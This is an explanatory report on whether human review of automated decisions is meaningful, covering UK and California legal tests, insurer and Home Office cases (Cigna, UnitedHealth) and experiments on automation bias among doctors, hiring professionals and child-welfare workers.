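If a person sets a simple rule in advance and the software only applies it, the ICO considers that the person made the decision, so the case falls outside these provisions. Its example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept. A benefits office might argue the same about software that rejects every applicant whose declared income is above a legal limit. It could hardly argue this about software that compares several records to assess whether a claim looks doubtful, because that software evaluates the applicant's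 information.

The ICO accepts that a reviewer can work from a machine's output. In another of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. Lateness is easy to check, but the ICO also tells organisations to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

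The ICO's draft says that organisations "should" keep a record of how the human took part, and that this involvement "must" come before the decision takes effect. The ICO therefore seems to treat the timing as a firmer requirement than the record.

None of this guidance is final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and its *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The previous version stays available until the new one is finished, and the new text will later inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The statutory test already applies, and organisations appear to need help with it. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful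 human involvement inconsistently, and the regulator suspects that many employers use solely automated decisions in recruitment.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator uses a similar test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Rijo reports that the duties under these rules start on 1 January 2027.

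California's rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office. Their definition is a useful comparison, though, because it requires the reviewer to consider more than the ICO's draft does. The ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which could mean only the information that the software used. California's reviewer must also analyse other relevant information. Suppose a claimant sends a letter explaining that last month's pay included a one-off sum for past work, but the software can't read letters. A caseworker who checked only the software's inputs might satisfy a narrow reading of the ICO's criterion, but would not meet California's.

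California's definition does not expressly require human review to come before the decision takes effect, but a reviewer who has to analyse the output to make the decision will usually need to see it first.

### Three versions of the benefits office

The tests are easier to compare if the benefits office keeps the same software and changes only what people do.

In the overnight version, refusals go out automatically each evening, and an officer reads one in 50 the following week. In the two-minute version, trained caseworkers approve each refusal before it goes out. They can open the claimant's documents and reject the software's recommendation on their own authority, but each handles 200 files a shift. In the full-file version, the caseworkers have the same training and powers but handle 20 files a shift, which gives them about 21 minutes per file. They read the documents, phone the claimant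 if something is unclear, and write down why they agree or disagree with the software.

| | Overnight | Two-minute | Full-file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person review the claim before the refusal takes effect? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can that person change the outcome? | Only afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person consider the relevant data? | In one case in fifty, too late | Possibly | Yes |
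| Likely result under the ICO's draft | Solely automated | Uncertain | Meaningful involvement |

Under the ICO's draft, the overnight version is solely automated, even for the refusals that the officer rereads, because the review comes too late. A UK office could still use this version if it provided the safeguards and met the extra conditions for any sensitive data. In the EU, the same office would probably need a law that authorises automated refusals.

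The full-file version should pass everywhere, but if the score combines hundreds of variables, even these caseworkers might not be able to tell why the software flagged a claim. They would then have to judge the claim largely on the documents, as a reviewer arguably should.

The two-minute version is the hardest to judge and probably the most common. On paper it meets nearly every criterion. Whether it meets the last depends on what the caseworkers do with the files, which may differ from claim to claim. If the logs show that a caseworker opened the documents for only ten of the day's 200 claims, there is a strong case that the other 190 refusals had no meaningful human involvement. The office would then be making decisions both with and without meaningful involvement in the same shift, using the same staff and button.

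The sensible course in the UK would be to treat all the refusals as solely automated and give every claimant the safeguards. The ICO recommends something similar when an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision affects significantly. An EU office would have to find a law authorising its refusals if it conceded that they were solely automated, so it has a stronger incentive than a UK office to insist that its caseworkers are really deciding.

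### What the tests leave open

None of the tests sets a minimum review time, which is reasonable because an HR manager may be able to check a lateness record in a minute, while a disputed income history could take an hour. But without a minimum, an office can call two minutes adequate and leave it to a regulator or court to disagree. A regulator could infer from the length of the documents that nobody read them, but it would have to argue this in each case.

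The tests also don't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. They concern the reviewer's position and conduct, so a conscientious caseworker can satisfy them while missing most of the software's mistakes. Suppose the full-file caseworkers correct only 30 of the year's 100 wrong refusals. Their involvement would still count as meaningful in law. The other 70 claimants could lose the special safeguards for automated decisions because a person had read their files, even though that review hadn't protected them from the software's mistakes. They may still have ordinary rights of appeal.

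The override rate, or the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is not enough to establish whether human review is real. Suppose the software recommends 2,000 refusals a year, 100 of them wrongly, and the caseworkers correct 30 and make no mistakes of their own. Their override rate is 1.5%. Another office, whose software makes only 30 mistakes in 2,000, would have the same rate if its caseworkers corrected them all. A court that saw only the override rate could mistake good reviewers for a rubber stamp, or a rubber stamp for good reviewers.

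The burden of proof is also unsettled. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, which helps a regulator that asks for evidence. But neither Article 22 nor the UK and Californian definitions state who must prove, in a dispute with an individual, that a review was real. The Amsterdam court in effect held Uber's thin explanation against it, but other courts may not do the same. This matters because the organisation has nearly all the evidence. A refused claimant usually cannot find out whether the caseworker opened the payslips or how long they had the file open, and the office may not know either if it logged only the approval.

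## How does human review become a formality in practice?

Outsiders occasionally see how reviewers work in practice, usually because a regulator asks, an employee leaks documents or a court orders a company to disclose them. The best-documented cases come from hiring and health insurance. In each case, the organisation could show that a person took the final step.

### Hiring managers and low scores

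Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported decisions that people made, but the ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

The tools typically give each candidate a "fit" score, based on written answers, tests or interviews. Employers said they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

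One ICO case study describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them. The manager gives real consideration to the successful candidates in the same round, so an assessor who sampled only their files would find careful review.

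In hiring, human review becomes a formality largely because of the number of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If all 10,000 candidates took the company's assessment and a manager spent five minutes on each result, the reviews would take 833 hours, or more than 20 weeks of full-time work. Employers buy assessment tools to avoid that work. The ICO observed a tension between efficiency and meaningful review, most noticeably when employers were rejecting people.

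The employers took part voluntarily, so they may differ from other employers, perhaps by being more careful. The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. It names no employers or tools and does not say how many employers were making solely automated decisions. It also examined processes, not outcomes, so its findings do not show that anyone was wrongly rejected. The ICO still wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates. All of them have committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

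Organisations describe their own oversight much more favourably. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check the outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight.

The survey covers AI of all kinds, including uses that involve no decision about a person, so it doesn't directly contradict the recruitment findings. It also relies on what organisations say about themselves. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO would presumably have said that they check outputs, since a manager who glances at a red score before rejecting a candidate has, in a sense, checked it.

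The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported making them in 2024. The ICO's impact assessment takes this as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that some businesses make automated decisions without recognising them. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

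An employer that misclassifies its tool will probably repeat the mistake in its data protection impact assessment. Some of the employers had not completed a full assessment before they started, and many of the assessments the ICO reviewed fell short of the legal minimum. But an employer could fill in every section and still write, in good faith, that managers review all the scores. It would then see no need for the safeguards that automated decisions require. The ICO found that this was why employers generally lacked those safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

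### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Some plans run by Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, also required a company doctor, called a medical director, to decide whether care was necessary.

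In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were refusing claims in bulk. The company had drawn up a list of the tests and treatments it would accept for each diagnosis. In a process Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", software compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches. Medical directors then signed off the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

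Internal documents seen by the reporters recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months.

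ProPublica's interviews suggest that Cigna designed the process to avoid the cost of manual review. Refusing a claim in the usual way could take a few hundred dollars of staff time, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, said that reviewing each refusal manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Spending a few hundred dollars to review each refusal would have wiped out that saving, so it depended on the doctors not opening the files.

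One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden had persistent bone pain, and a doctor suspected that he was short of vitamin D, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the company would rarely learn of its mistakes through appeals.

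Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that nobody is denied treatment because it reviews claims only after patients have received care. Patients whose claims are rejected can still be left with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

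Cigna's defence has some merit. A fast refusal can be correct if a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, because a doctor can apply that rule by comparing two codes. But van Terheyden's claim depended on symptoms and medical history, which the codes did not contain. Two former Cigna doctors also told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked information as basic as the patient's gender.

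Cigna also argued that its medical directors made the decisions, since they were the ones using the system. A federal judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans' wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this early stage, the judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not settle how long the doctors spent on each claim.

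The judge also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. The evidence before the court indicated that three of the six patients' insurance claims had not gone through PxDx, so people can evidently be wrong about whether software played a part in a denial. Cigna said that it sends a distinctive letter with each PxDx denial, and it had no such letters for those three patients.

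The case has not reached trial, which was set for 30 November 2027. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides asked the court to let them argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

Plaintiffs including the estates of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, according to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). UnitedHealth is the largest US insurer in the private version of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the patients allege that software replaced the doctors. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary,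 uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital.

Much of what the public knows about the staff's working conditions comes from the health news site STAT. An article collected by the AI Incident Database reports that naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the software projected. In 2023, it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One said she was fired for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

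For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. STAT described the 1% as an overall target, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, so a case manager could presumably offset one patient's long stay with another's short one. But a case manager whose patients generally needed more care than the software predicted would miss the target by judging them correctly.

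UnitedHealth told STAT that its physicians provide a check because they make the final decision before it refuses payment. STAT responded, in another article in the AI Incident Database, that those physicians were reviewing recommendations from case managers who worked under the 1% target. Even physicians who were free to disagree may have received cases that the case managers had prepared with the software's number in mind.

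The prediction may also have influenced the physicians. STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a case in which a naviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days in concluding that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The patient received the payment denial two days later. Her insurer was another company that had hired naviHealth, and a single case does not show how physicians usually worked.

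UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage, and in court it has called that idea a "faulty premise". A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases these decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. The court has not yet decided who is right.

In March 2026, the court did decide which documents the plaintiffs could see. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), UnitedHealth must hand over:

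- its policies for assessing nursing home claims since January 2017, before it started using nH Predict;
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care;
- documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and the names of the board's members.

The court did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data or rules, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the breach of contract claim. That claim depends on whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the coverage documents said they would. Records of how the company rewarded and disciplined them are probably better evidence of who made the decisions than the code is.

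The order also cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the software caused the increase or how many refusals were wrong.

This case is also some way from trial. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over defences and damages. One measure of damages in the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) is the amount that members allegedly overpaid for their insurance by paying for review they did not get.

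### The Home Office's reject button

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend cases for officials to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law and published its criticisms in 2024. Officials reportedly had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one. The Home Office replied that the tool follows rules and does not learn from data, and that a person remains responsible for each decision.

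That reply does not address the difference in effort. Suppose the benefits office adopted the same rule, and a written explanation took three minutes. A caseworker who rejected ten recommendations in a shift would spend half an hour on explanations, enough time to clear another 15 files at two minutes each. Caseworkers who were unsure about a claim would have a reason to accept the recommendation.

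Managers have good reasons to ask officials why they rejected a recommendation. The explanations can help managers find faults in the software, and some rejections will be mistakes. But accepting a wrong recommendation is also a mistake, and under this rule officials don't have to explain acceptances, so there is no explanation for anyone to check. The rule does not prove that officials accepted recommendations against their better judgment. Establishing that would require knowing how often they rejected recommendations and how often they should have.

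### Causes, and the records that reveal them

The cases involve different software and professions but similar working conditions. The table lists five causes of nominal review. For each cause, it gives a record that would reveal the problem and a true statement that an organisation could still make in its assessment. The UnitedHealth and Home Office examples are based on reports by journalists and campaigners.

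| Cause | Example | Record that would reveal it | What the assessment might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | Cigna's batches; 10,000 job applications | Decisions per reviewer per day, and time spent on each | "A qualified person reviews every case" |
| Targets that reward agreement or speed | UnitedHealth's 1% target; Cigna's monthly scorecards | Performance targets, scorecards and disciplinary records | "Reviewers use their own judgment" |
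| Missing information | Cigna's claims without patient records | Copies of what reviewers see on screen, and logs of the files they open | "Reviewers have access to all relevant records" |
| Extra work or risk for disagreeing | The Home Office's written explanations; discipline at naviHealth | The steps needed to accept and to reject, and each reviewer's override rate | "Reviewers can override any recommendation" |
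| Review after the outcome is practically fixed | UnitedHealth's physicians; candidates marked red | A history of who proposed the outcome, when, and under what instructions | "A person makes the final decision" |

An assessor who only reads policies would struggle to spot any of these causes, because the sentences in the last column describe what reviewers are allowed or supposed to do. In the ICO's case study, the manager's training records would have shown that the employer taught the right procedure. Organisations also tend to write assessments before they start using a system, when there are no logs to examine. If the number of cases doubles the following year, the description of the reviewers' powers will still be accurate.

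Responsibility for these matters is also often divided. A compliance team may write the assessment, while operations managers set the targets and the software company designs the screen. The compliance team at the benefits office could honestly report that caseworkers are allowed to reject any recommendation, without knowing that a manager had started ranking caseworkers by how many files they clear.

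Fixing one cause may do little if another remains. Even with an hour for each patient, UnitedHealth's case managers could still have felt bound by the 1% target. Cigna's doctors would have had little basis for disagreeing if they saw only codes, even without productivity scorecards. The causes can also reinforce each other. If reviewers have too many cases, even a short written explanation takes time they can hardly spare, and managers who see that reviewers rarely reject the software's output may conclude that it is accurate and assign still more cases.

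An assessor can tell from a log that a caseworker never opened a claimant's payslips, but not whether a caseworker who opened them read them properly. Average review times can also hide differences between cases. If a doctor spends a minute on one claim and then approves 49 others with a single click, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim, even though one patient has had a real, if brief, review. An assessor would need the time spent on each case, and would have to compare cases in which the software recommended refusal with the rest.

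Organisations often already collect some of this evidence to manage productivity. Cigna sent each medical director a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and the reporters later relied on a company spreadsheet of those cases. The benefits office probably has a similar report of how many files each caseworker clears per shift, which it could attach to its assessment.

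## Can reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

Cigna's doctors and naviHealth's case managers reportedly worked under pressure to be fast or to agree with the software, so their records can't show how well they would have reviewed cases without that pressure. Experiments come closer to showing this because participants are usually free to reject the software's advice, no manager ranks them by speed, and the researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

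Even if the benefits office abolishes its file quotas and lets caseworkers reject any recommendation without explaining why, automation bias may lead them to approve wrong refusals. They may also reject correct recommendations because of "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow software even when it is more accurate than they are. An office can have both problems at once.

### Earlier research

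Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots and others who monitor automated equipment. Green describes two kinds of error from this research. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it.

In 2019, Green and Chen studied how people use risk scores to make predictions. The scores could make participants more accurate, but participants who departed from a score were usually wrong to do so. Participants also showed racial bias in using the scores.

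US judges have the authority to depart from risk scores, and they often do. In several jurisdictions, they overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A departure isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge may properly consider facts that the score leaves out. But a racial gap between people with the same score is harder to defend.

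*Humanwashing* summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Working together also tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and to improve it when the AI wasn't.

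This is a demanding comparison. If a caseworker working alone decides 80% of claims correctly, the software 90% and the two together 86%, the combination counts as a loss, even though the caseworker does better with the software than alone. The comparison still matters to an assessor because the office is claiming that the caseworker makes the software safer, and in this example the caseworker's review would add mistakes overall.

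### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on professionals, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The 528 members of the public who served as the applicants had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to repay.

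Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if a chosen applicant had done well, although the average payment was only about €4 to €6. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- 460 people chose without any AI.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

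The researchers disclosed the bias by showing participants how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic, and they warned the last group that relying on its advice could lead them to discriminate. Participants could ignore the advice without penalty.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

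The AI's bias still affected participants' decisions. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, by about four percentage points when choosing between a woman and a man. This gap disappeared with the fair AI, while participants using the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. The longer report shows that the shift against women came mainly from male participants. Even if people reject the advice nearly half the time, a small, consistent influence is enough to change who gets hired over thousands of choices.

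The researchers' shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with or without AI. They overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

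These overrides did not improve the choices. Lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got back 120 if they had always followed it. Recruiters chose people who completed about 60 sums, compared with 65 for the people the AI recommended. Participants without AI did no better than chance. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test it on. But an assessor who saw only that reviewers rejected about 45% of even the strongest recommendations would probably have credited them with independent judgment.

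The experiment may be a little unfair to the participants, because it paid them for picking high performers and not for being fair. Someone who recognised the bias still had a reason to follow the advice. Many workplaces have similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

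Gaudeul and colleagues also found that participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants. Those given the generic AI rated it as fair as others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them about its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people had little insight into their own decisions. If the benefits office surveys its caseworkers about how critically they read the software's recommendations, it may therefore learn very little about how they actually read them.

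### Doctors with wrong advice

Several recent experiments with doctors measure what happens when the software is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

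*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a set with errors that the researchers had inserted into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

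The table gives the results alongside those of *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a study of clinicians who used software to help diagnose autism in children.

| Reviewers | What the researchers measured | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 81.3% | 24.8% |
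| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | Correct diagnoses | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Doctors with training in AI | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% (half the cases had wrong advice) |

The score for the doctors in the last row covers all six cases, including three with correct advice, which may be why they seem to have done much better than the radiologists. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the groups of doctors was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

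That trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included that comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without help.

Software that is usually right can still improve decisions overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about skin conditions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could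 change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. An office might reasonably accept 23 new errors in return for 110 corrections, but the results are less reassuring about whether physicians can catch the assistant's mistakes. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer in 31 and gave it up in 17.

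Nearly all of those failures came when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no supporting citation, but in only eight of 23 when they thought a citation supported the assistant. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were already inclined to agree may have been more willing to see support in the source. Still, wrong answers that appear well supported are probably among the hardest to catch.

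The results were less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. The new errors made up about 7% of all assessments, but more than half of the switches. This balance depends partly on how often the AI is wrong, so it may differ for other systems.

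### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to estimate the risk that a child will be removed from home or referred again. The tool displays the risk as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is at least 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

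In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a tool that had displayed some wrong scores because a technical fault made some database queries return zeros. They compared the displayed scores and the correct ones with the workers' decisions. Those decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so the workers weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

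The workers were making real decisions about families, so the finding carries more weight than a laboratory result of the same size. But it is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. "Wrong" here also means only that the tool had miscalculated, so the study shows that workers resisted miscalculated scores, but not whether their decisions were right for the children.

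Two later studies of child protection are also encouraging. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the Allegheny tool would have made more racially unequal decisions on its own than the workers made with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. The two results are compatible because the first study compares the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, while the second compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced.

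The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see a tool's prediction for each family. When workers had the tool, children came to less harm and racial disparities were smaller. The workers also talked more about information that complemented what the tool used. This comparison shows that workers used the tool well overall, but it is weaker evidence of how many of the tool's mistakes they caught.

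In a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, Maryland judges had more mixed results with recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. So the same reviewers may be good at catching errors in one direction but poor at catching them in the other. In a benefits office, for example, caseworkers who worry about fraud might catch most of the software's wrong approvals but few of its wrong refusals.

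### Why some reviewers did better

The clearest difference between the Allegheny workers and the participants in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment is that the workers had information their tool did not use. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records, while the tool used only the administrative data. In the experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the participants the same few facts about each applicant, so a participant who disagreed with the AI had nothing further to check.

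The kind of error may also matter. When the Allegheny tool counted a family's history as zero, a worker with the records open could see the missing history. The generic AI's bias was much harder to see in a single decision, because a man with a slightly higher grade than a woman can look like a reasonable choice. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are, how capable the reviewer is, and whether the available interventions work.

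Experience helps reviewers catch mistakes, but how much is uncertain. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the advice was wrong, but they still misread over half of those images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation study, found that the odds of automation bias differed by a factor of about 11 between two levels of training. Only 20 residents took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

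The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about effort gives some support to the earlier concern about the Home Office's rule, which required officials to explain rejections but not acceptances.

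These comparisons don't prove what caused the differences, because the Allegheny workers and the hiring professionals also differed in their jobs, tools and the stakes of their decisions. A better test would use one group of reviewers and one set of errors, and vary only whether the reviewers had information that the software lacked.

### Attempts to help reviewers

Giving reviewers explanations has had mostly disappointing results, even though seeing why the software made a recommendation should help them spot a bad reason. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

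In other studies that Green reviews, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, sometimes even when the explanations were unrelated to how the software worked. Making a model more transparent also reduced people's ability to notice and correct its errors. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and working with it over several rounds.

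The dermatology citations suggest that an explanation might help when it gives the reviewer something to compare with the answer. Physicians who found no support in the cited sources nearly always resisted the wrong advice. For the benefits office, a link to the payslip the software relied on would probably be more useful than a chart of the factors behind its score. But caseworkers would have to open the payslip, and sometimes it would seem to justify a wrong refusal.

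Some researchers have asked people to reach their own conclusion before they see the software's. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared showing doctors the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources in both cases, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone in either.

Deciding first does not guarantee that reviewers will keep a correct answer, since the dermatologists had written down their own answers and still gave up 17 correct ones. But if caseworkers record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears, the office can later see who changed their mind, in which direction, and whether the change was an improvement. This takes longer, because caseworkers have to work through each claim as if they had no software.

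**Training.** Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from ChatGPT's altered recommendations. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In older research on automation, people also remained biased after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Training may have other benefits, such as teaching people to use the software efficiently, but an office should not treat a completed course as evidence that reviewers will catch errors.

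**Accountability.** De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their decisions. They suggest that this matters for judges and other officials in public view. But holding reviewers accountable for agreeing with a system is very different from holding them accountable for accuracy. UnitedHealth's case managers reportedly had to answer for missing the 1% target, which would have given them a reason to follow the software more closely.

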